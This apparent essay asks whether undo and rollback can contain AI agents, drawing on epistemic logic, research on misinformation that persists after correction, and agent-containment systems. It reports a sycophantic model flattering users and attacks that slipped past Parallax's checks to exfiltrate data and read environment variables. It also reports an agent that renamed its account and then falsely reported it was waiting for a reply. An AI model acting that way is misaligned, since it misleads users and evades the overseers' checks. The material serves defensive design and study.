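One person's record can make any outcome at most exp(ε) times as likely. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

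Suppose an observer wants to know whether the hospital used a patient's record and then deleted it, or never had it. If the hospital trains the second model from scratch with fresh noise, that model uses the same data in both cases and gives no evidence either way. The first model can change the odds by a factor of at most exp(ε), so an observer who starts with even odds can become at most 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1, and 73% sure when it is 1. When ε is 5, the limit is above 99%, so the patient has hardly any protection.

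A patient who stays in the data is worse off, because their record affects both models. The limit on the change in the odds is then exp(2ε), so the observer can become up to 88% sure when ε is 1. Each time the hospital deletes another record and publishes a new model, the limit weakens for everyone who remains. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* tested differential privacy as a defence and measured how much accuracy the model lost. The hospital has to accept some loss of accuracy when it trains the first model, before any patient has asked for a deletion, because adding noise to the second model cannot hide what the first has already revealed.

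## Beliefs that outlast a correction

A hospital can retrain a model without a patient's record, but it can't make a person who has read the record unlearn it. Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how information changes what people know, explains exactly why.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains the idea with a card game. Ann and Bob each receive a card that is either red or white, and each sees only their own. Both cards are red. Bob doesn't know the color of Ann's card, so he considers two deals possible. Ann then truthfully says that she has a red card, and Bob rules out the deal in which her card is white, leaving only the real one.

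Let *p* stand for "Ann has a red card". Write *K p* for "Bob knows *p*" and [*p*!] for "after a truthful public announcement of *p*". Then

[*p*!] *K p*

holds in every situation. (If *p* is false, nobody can truthfully announce it, and the formula holds trivially.) In *Muddy Waters* (van Ditmarsch, 2025), the contrast is with *p* → *K p*, which would mean that Bob knows *p* whenever it is true. That is often wrong, since Bob knew nothing about Ann's card until she spoke. The announcement eliminates every possibility in which *p* is false, and Bob knows whatever is true in all the possibilities that remain.

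A later announcement *q* can eliminate more possibilities, but it can't bring any back. So for any plain fact *p*,

*K p* → [*q*!] *K p*.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "once you know a fact, you know it forever." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) adds that a plain fact becomes common knowledge once someone announces it: everyone who hears it knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. After the purchasing agent's email, the supplier knows that the firm has asked about notice, and the manager knows that the supplier knows, so neither can go back to bargaining as if the question had never come up.

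The rule covers only plain facts because some statements are about what the reader doesn't know. "The firm is thinking of leaving, and you don't know it" may be true when the manager writes it, but it is false once the supplier has read and believed it, because the supplier then knows that the firm is thinking of leaving. Repeating the sentence would not make it true again.

### Changing a fact and changing what people know

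People can still know that something was true after it stops being true. Logicians model such changes with what van Ditmarsch calls public assignments, which give a statement a new truth value in front of everyone. Suppose Ann truthfully tells Bob that she has a red card, then swaps it for a white one while he watches. Bob now knows that "Ann has a red card" is false, but he still knows that she had one when she spoke.

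Simple announcement logic has no past tense, so it can't express what was true before an announcement unless the statement includes a time, such as "Ann had a red card at noon". *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (2014) instead keeps the earlier situation inside the model of the later one. The announcement doesn't change what was true of the earlier situation, so a single model describes what people knew before and after.

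Suppose an agent changes a price file and someone then restores it. A colleague who saw the agent's version can learn that the old prices are back, but still knows what the agent's prices were.

These logics model people as more orderly than they are. In the simplest version, every announcement is true, everyone believes it, and nobody forgets. The logic also fails when somebody changes their mind. In an example from *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026), Alice believes that she locked her office door, and Bob tells her that it was open. The standard method eliminates every possibility in which the door was closed. Alice had already ruled out every possibility in which it was open, so none are left, and she ends up believing both that the door was open and that it was not.

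The usual repair is to rank possibilities by how plausible they seem instead of eliminating them. Bob's remark then makes an open door the most plausible possibility. But Belardinelli and Zhang show that such a ranking can't represent what happens when Bob says only that the door *might* be open and Alice becomes unsure whether it is. If Alice believes that the door was closed, their own method adds possibilities in which it was open. Otherwise, it does nothing.

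Losing a belief in this way still does not restore the supplier's earlier state of mind. Before the email, the supplier had no reason to doubt that the contract would continue. If the manager now writes that the firm might stay after all, the supplier may stop expecting to lose the contract but will probably be left in doubt. A firmer denial would be a lie, because the firm was looking for another supplier.

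### What people keep after a retraction

Information also continues to shape people's judgements after they learn that it was never true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

The best-known experiment is by Johnson and Seifert, who had people read about a warehouse fire. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the method. Participants read 10 to 15 statements about an event, one at a time. An early statement suggests a cause, in this case carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. Participants then answer open questions, such as what could have caused the explosions, and many still mention the flammable liquids. Some do so even though they remember the correction or were warned beforehand that misinformation tends to persist.

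*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard design, which has three groups. One group reads the false cause and a correction, another reads the false cause without a correction, and a third never reads the false cause. If *R*, *U* and *N* are how much these groups respectively rely on the false cause, then *U* − *R* is how much the correction reduced that reliance, and *R* − *N* is the excess that remains. Corrections usually make *R* smaller than *U* but often leave it larger than *N*.

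The third group shows what people would believe if nobody had made the false statement, so *R* − *N* measures residue in people's beliefs. A psychologist can create that group by assigning participants at random, but the manager has no identical second supplier who never received the email.

Misinformation has, on average, a small effect on beliefs after a correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of *r* = −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no effect. This result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.045). The effect could still be larger in particular cases.

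Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 results and found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief in misinformation (*r* = 0.35). The effect was 0.48 for misinformation invented for the experiment but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Corrections were also weaker in politics (0.15) and marketing (0.18) than in health (0.27). An experiment that uses an invented story about a warehouse therefore probably makes correction look easier than it is when people have a stake in the answer.

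Researchers have disagreed about whether corrections of science misinformation work. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, analysed 74 reports covering 60,861 people and concluded that corrections had, on average, not worked. They estimated an effect of *d* = 0.11, about a tenth of a standard deviation, with a margin of error that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed this finding in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In their reply (2025), Chan and Albarracín explained that they had combined studies of several approaches to correction, including debunking and belief updating. It is hard to tell from such an average how well any one approach works.

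Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they told a coherent story, fitted what the audience already believed, and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when time had passed. A manager correcting an agent's false statement should therefore do so quickly, from the same address, and give the true explanation. The undo command only restores the sender's files and sends nothing to the person who was misled.

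The advice to supply an explanation fits one theory of the effect. People reading about an event build a mental model of what caused what, and a retraction removes the cause without replacing it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* presents evidence that the effect comes from trouble updating this model. In one story used in this research, a waterworks closes because of dead fish. Readers first learn that a company dumped toxic chemicals, then that the company was not responsible. They may still blame the company, perhaps because they need some explanation for the dead fish.

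Inoculation, which prepares people in advance to resist misleading information, can also help. In *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022), inoculated participants relied less on the misinformation when the correction came from a highly credible source. Without inoculation, the source's credibility made no difference. Participants' belief in the misinformation predicted how much they relied on it, but their belief in the retraction did not. Someone may accept that a newspaper has withdrawn a story and still think the story was partly true.

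A false claim doesn't always keep its influence after it is retracted. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read one false, damaging claim about a person. The claim badly hurt the person's reputation, but only one experiment found any harm remaining after a retraction, and that harm was small. The combined results gave no conclusive evidence of lasting harm.

### Beliefs formed with AI

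An agent can also change its user's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated.

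Changes in political opinion were less durable in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the conspiracy study, the model challenged people's beliefs with specific evidence, while the political study covered hundreds of issues, so the difference may come from the subject as much as from the model. Nobody tried to reverse the change in either study, so the results show how long such beliefs last when nobody corrects them, as when a user rewinds a conversation and says nothing more about it.

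Clark and Lewandowsky tested warnings about deepfakes in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). Across three experiments, several hundred people watched an AI-made video in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were told the video was fake. The warning did not remove the video's influence, and even people who said they believed the warning still used the video to judge the person's guilt. This matches the older experiments, in which people remember a correction and still reason from the false claim.

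In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after a great many people had used it. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as too eager to please, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began a return to the earlier version on April 28 that took about a day. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good.

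About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI documented what it had changed in the model and when it reversed the change, but it published no measurement of how many people had acted on the bad advice or what they still believed after the rollback. To measure these effects, it would have needed to follow comparable users of the old and new versions. A small trial before the release compared the two, but OpenAI reported only that users seemed to like the new one. The old conversations also stayed in users' accounts, so when someone resumed one, the restored model received the withdrawn version's flattery as input.

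We can't infer from this that the update did lasting harm to many people. Most conversations with ChatGPT are about ordinary things, and a few days of flattery may have left most users unchanged. But the speed of the rollback isn't evidence for or against lasting harm.

### Rolling back an agent's own beliefs

Agents might seem to escape the problem, since software can delete what a model has read. *Revisable by Design* holds that they do, because it assumes a program can always roll back an agent's beliefs, just as it can roll back the agent's context.

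The paper tests a method built on this idea. When a user changes a request halfway through a task, the software finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, cuts the context back to just before that action, compensates for what it can and carries on. In simulated jobs such as planning an event, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, against 3.17 for starting again, which was not a statistically significant difference. The method threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, which saves the user time. But the scores rate the finished work, so they can't show whether the deleted steps still affected the agent's choices.

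Cutting the context restores an agent's beliefs only if they are stored nowhere else. With Zhang and Yang's stale caches, the model kept using a branch that was no longer in its transcript. Long-term memory can also preserve a belief. If the purchasing agent saves a note that a supplier is unreliable, cutting the context removes the step in which it wrote the note, but the note remains and the agent may read it next week. A designer can include the memory in the checkpoint, though Google's ADK, for example, leaves user information that persists across sessions unchanged.

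False beliefs are harder to correct once they have spread to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a web page and tells a budgeting agent that a new supplier offers a 10% discount. The manager spots the mistake and rewinds the purchasing agent. The budgeting agent still has the false discount in its context and perhaps in a forecast. The purchasing agent no longer has any record of the message, so it can't send a correction. If it later asks the budgeting agent about prices, it may get its own mistake back and treat it as confirmation from a second source.

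Belardinelli and Zhang extend their logic to private events, in which one agent loses a belief and the others do not. Rewinding a single agent is one such event. To remove the belief from every agent, the software would need a record, kept outside the agents, of who told what to whom, and would have to rewind or correct each recipient.

### Keeping the lesson on purpose

Sometimes the designer wants a belief to survive. An agent that forgets everything about a failed attempt is likely to fail in the same way again. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore restore the agent's surroundings and its context but keep a separate memory of what it learned. In their notation, a rollback from step *t* to an earlier step *r* is

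(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *M*) → (*s*ᵣ, *h*ᵣ, *M*⁺),

where *s* is the state of the environment, *h* is the agent's history on the current branch and *M* is the memory. The first two go back to step *r*. The memory moves forward to *M*⁺, which includes lessons from the branch that the agent is about to abandon.

The memory holds the goal, general knowledge about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It excludes the agent's current situation by design. For example, it may record that a drawer contained a key, but not that the agent is holding it, because the rollback has put the key back.

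In one example, the agent has to put a soap bottle on a toilet in a simulated house. It searches three cabinets, finds a spray bottle and puts that on the toilet instead. The rollback returns the spray bottle to its cabinet, but the agent's memory still lists what the three cabinets contain. On the second attempt, the agent skips those cabinets, looks on the countertop and finds the soap.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. With each of three language models, its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. They also ran the science tasks with one half of the system removed at a time.

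| Model | Restores and keeps lessons | Keeps lessons only | Restores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.8% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 75.6% | 74.2% |

The combination did best with every model, though for the weakest model it beat restoring alone by just over a point. On the questions that require tools, however, the system did slightly worse with Qwen3.8-27B than a method that reflects on its mistakes without restoring anything.

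A false lesson can survive a rollback just as well as a true one. In another household task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, which left it unable to pick up anything else, and every later attempt produced the message "Nothing happens." The system wrongly concluded, and recorded several times, that the cloth could not be picked up. The fourth rollback went back far enough to empty the agent's hand, so it could have picked up the cloth. But the agent immediately picked up the towel again, and its memory still contained advice to avoid the cloth. After nine rollbacks and 100 steps, it had not finished the task.

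The fourth rollback had restored the right state, but Yu and colleagues attribute the failure's return partly to the retained memory. This resembles the continued influence effect, though the cause is simpler. The software includes the false lesson in the model's input at every step, and nothing retracts it.

Better lessons would help, but they would not make the undo complete. Write *f*(*s*, *h*, *M*) for the agent's next action. If the rollback had removed every effect of the abandoned branch on the agent's behaviour, then

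*f*(*s*, *h*, *M*⁺) = *f*(*s*, *h*, *M*)

would hold in every situation the agent could meet afterwards. But a lesson is useful only if it changes what the agent does in at least one of them. A memory that helps the agent is therefore residue by definition, and a memory that leaves no residue in its behaviour is useless.

Whether it matters that the agent remembers what was undone depends on why the manager pressed undo. If the agent wasted an hour on a supplier that had gone out of business, he wants it to remember. If it opened a file of confidential salaries, he wants it to behave as though it had never seen them, and even the note "the salary file is not relevant to this task" reveals that the file exists. If a web page it read in the abandoned branch gave a fraudulent address for payments, a summary of "what we learned" could carry the address into the next attempt. Yu and colleagues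 designed their agent's memory to treat observations from an abandoned branch as history that the agent must check again, but they tested it with honest mistakes and no attackers. The same undo command can't serve for both remembering and forgetting unless the manager can specify which kind of mistake he is undoing.

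## Can an agent be contained by reversing what it does?

Some designers use undo for safety as well as convenience. They rely on it to contain an agent, which means limiting the harm it can do even if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes reversal one of four principles for building agents that stay safe under those conditions.

Parallax assumes that an attacker may already control the language model, so it lets the model only propose actions. A separate program that the model cannot change checks each proposal and carries out the ones that pass. Before this program overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, it saves a copy of what was there. If a harmful action gets past the checks, the user can restore the copy. Under this principle, no action "within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible."

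The best argument for saving copies is that checks can miss harmful actions and block legitimate ones. Fokou fed 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones directly into the checking program. With its default settings, the program stopped 277 of the harmful actions and allowed all the legitimate ones. With its strictest settings, it stopped all 280 but also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou had added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so attacks that nobody has tried yet would probably succeed more often. An operator must therefore block a good deal of ordinary work or let some harm through, and a reliable undo makes that harm easier to accept.

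Copies are also quick to make. Wang and Zheng's file system creates a branch almost instantly, while the classifiers in Parallax typically took almost two seconds to check an action. Undo can also make an agent more capable, as STRATUS showed with cloud repairs. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and surroundings together so that it can try again with what it learned.

Most of what agents do also seems to be reversible. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude could see only one call at a time, though. Long coding jobs also involve many small file edits, so they count for more in a sample of calls than they would in a sample of tasks.

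If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, which would leave many jobs with none. The average matters less when an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker chooses which calls to make.

A saved copy could undo only one of the three attacks that got past Parallax's default checks, the deletion of a temporary file. Another attack sent data to a web address that looked legitimate, and no copy could bring the data back. The third listed the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. That command changes nothing, so there is nothing to restore, but its output may end up in the model's context.

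Fokou acknowledges that Parallax cannot reverse sent emails, published messages or requests to outside services, and recommends that a person approve any such irreversible action. Fokou claims that reversal limits damage on the user's own machine, but the evaluation did not test this directly. It measured blocked attacks, false alarms and delay, but not how well users could recover.

### What a complete reversal requires

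Undo would contain an agent completely only if four conditions held:

1. Someone notices the error in time.
2. The checkpoint covers everything that later behaviour depends on.
3. Nothing has reached an observer who will not roll back.
4. The rollback itself neither reveals information nor makes used permissions valid again.

Agents are poor at noticing their own errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) had Claude trace the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the faulty state.

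These runs all failed, so they exclude any in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. A person watching might also notice more. But a long gap between an error and its symptom is a problem for any undo that expires. By default, Parallax keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. If an agent made 200 file changes and the same gap applied, about 134 changes would separate the error from the symptom, and the snapshot from before the error would already have been deleted.

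Even a timely restore may not help. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again.

Checkpoints often leave out something that matters. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not change the account's name back. Zhang and Yang's stale caches caused the opposite problem. The transcript was correct, but the model still attended to the deleted branch. Wu and colleagues found both kinds of failure, and also steps that ran differently the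 second time.

The condition about observers fails as soon as a search query or an email reaches its recipient. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, scrubbing the agent's record afterwards hid nothing from the services that had received its calls.

A rollback can itself do harm. In unXpec, the time taken to clean up a cache revealed a secret, and Brizinov used GitHub's public record of deletions to find keys that people had tried to remove. Zheng and colleagues showed that a restore can repeat a payment or make a used approval valid again. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covers. None of the 435 measured how well a system reverses a tool's effects once the permission for them has lapsed.

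Undo is still useful when some of these conditions fail. The purchasing manager is better off with the old price file back, even though the supplier has read the email. The danger is that he sees an undo button, assumes he can reverse whatever the agent does, and lets it send email without asking him first.

### How the definition of state decides the answer

Whether an undo succeeded depends on what you count as part of the world. A formula from research on side effects makes this easy to see. Krakovna and colleagues, whose sushi example appeared earlier, wanted to penalise an agent for closing off possibilities that would otherwise have stayed open. They first define reachability. *R*(*s*; *x*) is the highest value the agent can achieve, by any way of acting, of

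E[γᴺ],

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from state *s* to state *x*, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ is 1, *R*(*s*; *x*) is simply the agent's best chance of ever reaching *x*.

Let *s* be the present state, *s*′ the state with which to compare it, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and *S* the set of all possible states. The relative reachability penalty is

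*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *x* in *S*. For each state, the formula measures how much harder the agent has made it to get there. Gains in reachability count as zero, so opening one door can't make up for closing another.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to *s*′. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it is the same for all irreversible damage. An agent that has broken one vase already receives the full penalty, so it has no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more. In one of their tests, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Whichever way it pushed, it could not put everything back exactly as it was, so the simpler penalty gave it no reason to avoid jamming the box into a corner. Relative reachability did give it a reason, because a box in a corner makes many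 more states unreachable.

Suppose the purchasing agent publishes the firm's price list, a competitor reads it as soon as it appears, and the agent then takes it down. Let γ = 1.

If the state records only whether the list is public, there are two states, "private" and "public", and the agent can always move from one to the other. After the removal, the list is private, just as if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

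½ × [(1 − 1) + (1 − 1)] = 0.

It would have been zero even while the list was public, because the agent could still take it down.

If the state also records what the competitor knows, there are three states: "private and unread", "public and read", and "private and read". An agent that had done nothing could still reach all three. After publishing and removing the list, it can no longer reach "private and unread". The penalty is

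⅓ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1)] = ⅓.

The agent's actions and the formula are the same in both cases, but only the second description includes the competitor's memory. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing instead. Under that comparison, publishing the list scores ⅓ and removing it scores 0, so the removal adds no harm but doesn't cancel the harm from publishing.

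A different formula would not solve the problem, because any measure that uses only descriptions of situations must treat two situations with the same description as the same. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews several such measures and finds that a later proposal, the future tasks approach, is equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic environments.

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, point out that research on side effects had concentrated on physical damage and largely missed changes in what others know or believe. Those changes include gaining true beliefs, such as learning about one's own surprise party. In one of their simulations, a robot cooks in a kitchen where a cupboard contains expired food. The cupboard door is easy to close again, but if the robot leaves it open, the next person finds the food, eats it and falls ill. A robot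 with an ordinary reward left it open, and so did one that planned as though the person could see everything. Only a robot that took account of what the person would and wouldn't observe took the extra step of closing it. The researchers had written out the person's possible behaviour by hand, which nobody can do for a real supplier.

If observers are part of the state, somebody has to decide which observers and which knowledge matter. If the state includes everything that anybody knows, no undo ever succeeds, because the manager remembers pressing the button. The basic formula doesn't distinguish between important and trivial knowledge, because it gives every state equal weight. It scores publishing a lunch menu the same as publishing a price list. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights that people could help to set. They also note that the exact calculation is impractical for anything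 much larger than their toy worlds.

The same choice affects how people label real tools. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents can use and sorted them by how far their effects can be reversed. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. In the registry, 31 of the sampled tools were classed as exactly restorable, but only two were in that class after the review. Of the 148 tools that received a rating in the review, 67 were rated harder to reverse than in the registry and only six were rated easier. Waghmare and Sufi trace some of the differences to assumptions about who might observe the change, so developers who rely on a tool's label also rely on someone's view of which observers count.

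### How far the processor comparison holds

Simha Sethumadhavan's essay in Computer Architecture Today starts from the point that designers settled long ago what counts as a processor's state. An attacker can steer either a processor or an agent towards a wrong guess, but only the processor has a fixed definition of what to restore afterwards. Agents have no agreed interface that defines their operations, their state, how long that state lasts or what should trigger a recovery. Claude Code and Copilot can therefore restore different sets of files after the same mistake, even though both work as documented.

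Agents also have much more time than processors to leave residue. A processor that waits 300 cycles at three gigahertz checks its guess after 100 nanoseconds. According to Anthropic, the typical turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, which is 450 million times as long. One in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. In that time, an agent can write to several services, and people can read and act on what it wrote.

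A processor can also always check its guess, because the missing number eventually arrives from memory. An agent that has misunderstood a request has no comparable check. The email to the supplier went out as the agent intended, so no error message revealed the mistake.

In other ways the comparison makes the agent's problem look harder than it is. Researchers needed precise timing and statistics to read a secret from a processor's cache, whereas a search query or an email is plain text. That makes it easier for an outsider to exploit, but also easier for the owner to find. A program between the agent and the network can record every request and show the owner what has left the firm. Processor users in 2017 had no way to list the cache lines that wrong guesses had loaded.

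The larger difference is that delay is usually less of a problem for an agent than for a processor. In Behnia and colleagues' simulations, holding back every uncertain instruction made programs several times slower, but an email can usually wait ten minutes in an outbox without harming anyone. Delay is the most reliable defence against Spectre, and agents can use it for many of their riskiest actions, though not for those whose results they need before they can continue.

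Sethumadhavan expects financial incentives to determine which residue gets cleaned up. Companies fix corrupted files and leftover junk because users see them and complain, but users don't see a summary of their documents on somebody else's server. Each company can also pass responsibility to another. The model's provider can say that whoever deploys the agent should isolate its effects. The deployer can pass the job to the makers of the software that runs the agent, those makers can pass it to the operating system, and the chip maker can pass it back to software. The user bears the combined risk and is least able to inspect any of it.

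Some of this prediction has already come true. Google's ADK makes developers responsible for restoring outside systems. Fokou leaves side channels in the language model out of Parallax's scope as a "model-level concern". Both positions are reasonable for the product concerned, but neither Google nor Fokou can tell the user who will handle what they leave out. Sethumadhavan thinks every party should fix its own leaks, and that doing so would be much easier now, while companies are still designing these systems, than after years of attacks.

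### What European law requires

A law could assign some of this responsibility. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse the output" and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

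The article refers to reversing the system's output, which is narrower than reversing its consequences. Suppose a system rejects an applicant and a recruiter later reverses the decision. By then, the applicant may have taken another job, and the article's wording doesn't require anyone to undo that. But the article also says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company that offered only a way to reverse outputs might struggle to show that it had done enough.

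These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that this law came into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies the new dates to the whole group of sections that contains Article 14.

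An agent that orders supplies for a firm is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so the purchasing manager would have to make his own arrangements.

### Sorting the purchasing agent's actions

The manager could start by listing what the agent may do and choosing a way to handle each action before it happens.

| Action | How to handle it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the price file | Undo | Checking for later edits by other people |
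| Saving a note about a supplier in its memory | Undo, with the memory in the checkpoint | Losing useful lessons as well |
| Emailing the current supplier | Hold until the manager approves | Waiting, and a later reply |
| Paying a deposit | Hold until the manager approves | Waiting |
| Putting the price file in a public repository | Hold until the manager approves | A colleague waits for the file |
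| Searching for rival suppliers | Limit beforehand | Vaguer results, and labels for sensitive topics |
| Logging in to a supplier's ordering system | Limit beforehand | Issuing and replacing narrow keys |

Undo works well for the price file because the firm controls the only copy. But if a customer has already received a quote based on the wrong price, restoring the file does not withdraw the quote.

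The email, the payment and the repository all give other people something, and the manager can judge each one separately in a few seconds. In the original example, he would have rejected the email, so the supplier would never have learned that the firm was looking elsewhere. Holding a payment doesn't prevent the agent from repeating it after a restore, so the firm needs a separate safeguard against duplicates.

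Searches are harder to hold for approval, because the agent needs the results to continue and may run dozens of them. Approval also doesn't change what a search reveals. The firm can instead limit what each search reveals. For example, the agent can look up "packaging suppliers" without naming the product or the current supplier, or use a directory the firm has already downloaded. For the ordering system, the firm can give the agent a key that expires within a day and can read prices but not place orders. If the key leaks, the firm can revoke it.

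Approvals take time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count how often different rules would have made the agent stop and ask for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, requiring approval for every action except reads would have led to 1,895 requests, or 1.57 per run. A manager who gives an agent 20 such tasks a day would face about 31 requests, which would take about half an hour at a minute each.

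That rule also missed attacks. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that carried out the attack in 29 of the successful runs, and the rule would have stopped 18 of them. They then tried a stricter rule for agents that have already read some data. It requires a person's approval before any call that could send the data out, including a visit to a web page, unless the destination is on an approved list. This rule would have stopped all 29 attacks and required only nine more approvals in the runs without an attack. It stopped the additional 11 only because it treated web visits as possible disclosures; when the researchers counted them as ordinary reads, the total fell back to 18. A replay can't show what happens after a person refuses, or how often people approve something they should have refused.

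The agent also has to wait for an answer. In Parallax, a request for approval expires after five minutes by default and counts as a refusal, so a manager in a meeting may return to find the task blocked. An outbox without a deadline avoids this but delays everything that depends on the message.

People who have to approve many actions tend to stop doing so. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if it is easy to use, but the argument is sound for file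 edits, which a user can inspect and undo. It doesn't work for an email, because the supplier may have read it by the time the manager steps in.

Approving only the actions that need it would solve much of this. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, the manager would see eight requests for every 1,000 tool calls. But somebody has to label the tools correctly. Many tools come with their makers' hints about whether they only read data or might destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their registry for 481 tools and found 118 mismatches. Software that relied on the hints would have run 20 tools without the approval the registry requires, and would have requested approval for 41 others that don't need it under the registry. The registry is itself a draft, so these figures measure disagreement, not error. They still suggest that a firm should check the labels for the few tools that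 can send messages, spend money or publish files.

### Where reversal is enough

Suppose the manager wants the agent to reorganise the price file by product. The firm gives the agent a copy of the file on a disposable machine with no network connection and no passwords or keys. When the agent has finished, the manager looks at the result and either copies the new file out or rejects it. The firm then deletes the machine in either case.

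Undo works here because the setup meets all four conditions. The manager can take a week to notice a mistake, since nothing leaves the machine until he copies it out. The firm discards the whole machine, so nobody has to track which files changed. This also removes edits made through shell commands, which Claude Code's rewind would miss. No outside service receives anything. The machine holds no approvals or keys that a later restore could bring back, and an outsider can't learn anything about the prices from its deletion.

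The language model usually runs on another company's servers, so that company would receive the price file. A firm that can't accept this could run an open-weight model on the machine. The firm also has to start the next attempt with a fresh cache, or the rejected work could still influence the model. If the machine shares a processor with strangers' programs, a Spectre-type attack is possible in principle, and a firm with very sensitive data might pay for its own processor.

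Deleting the machine protects the firm only from work that the manager rejects, so somebody still has to review whatever the firm keeps. If the manager copies out a file with a wrong price, the mistake survives the deletion and customers may see it. Programs are riskier than price lists because they run after they leave the machine. Parallax, for example, checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents.

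Much of today's agent work could run this way, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. But coding agents often need to download other people's code, which means sending a request to an outside service. If the firm allows that connection, the service receives the names of the packages the agent asked for, even if the manager later discards the work. The firm could avoid this by keeping its own copies of common packages, but it would have to store and update them.
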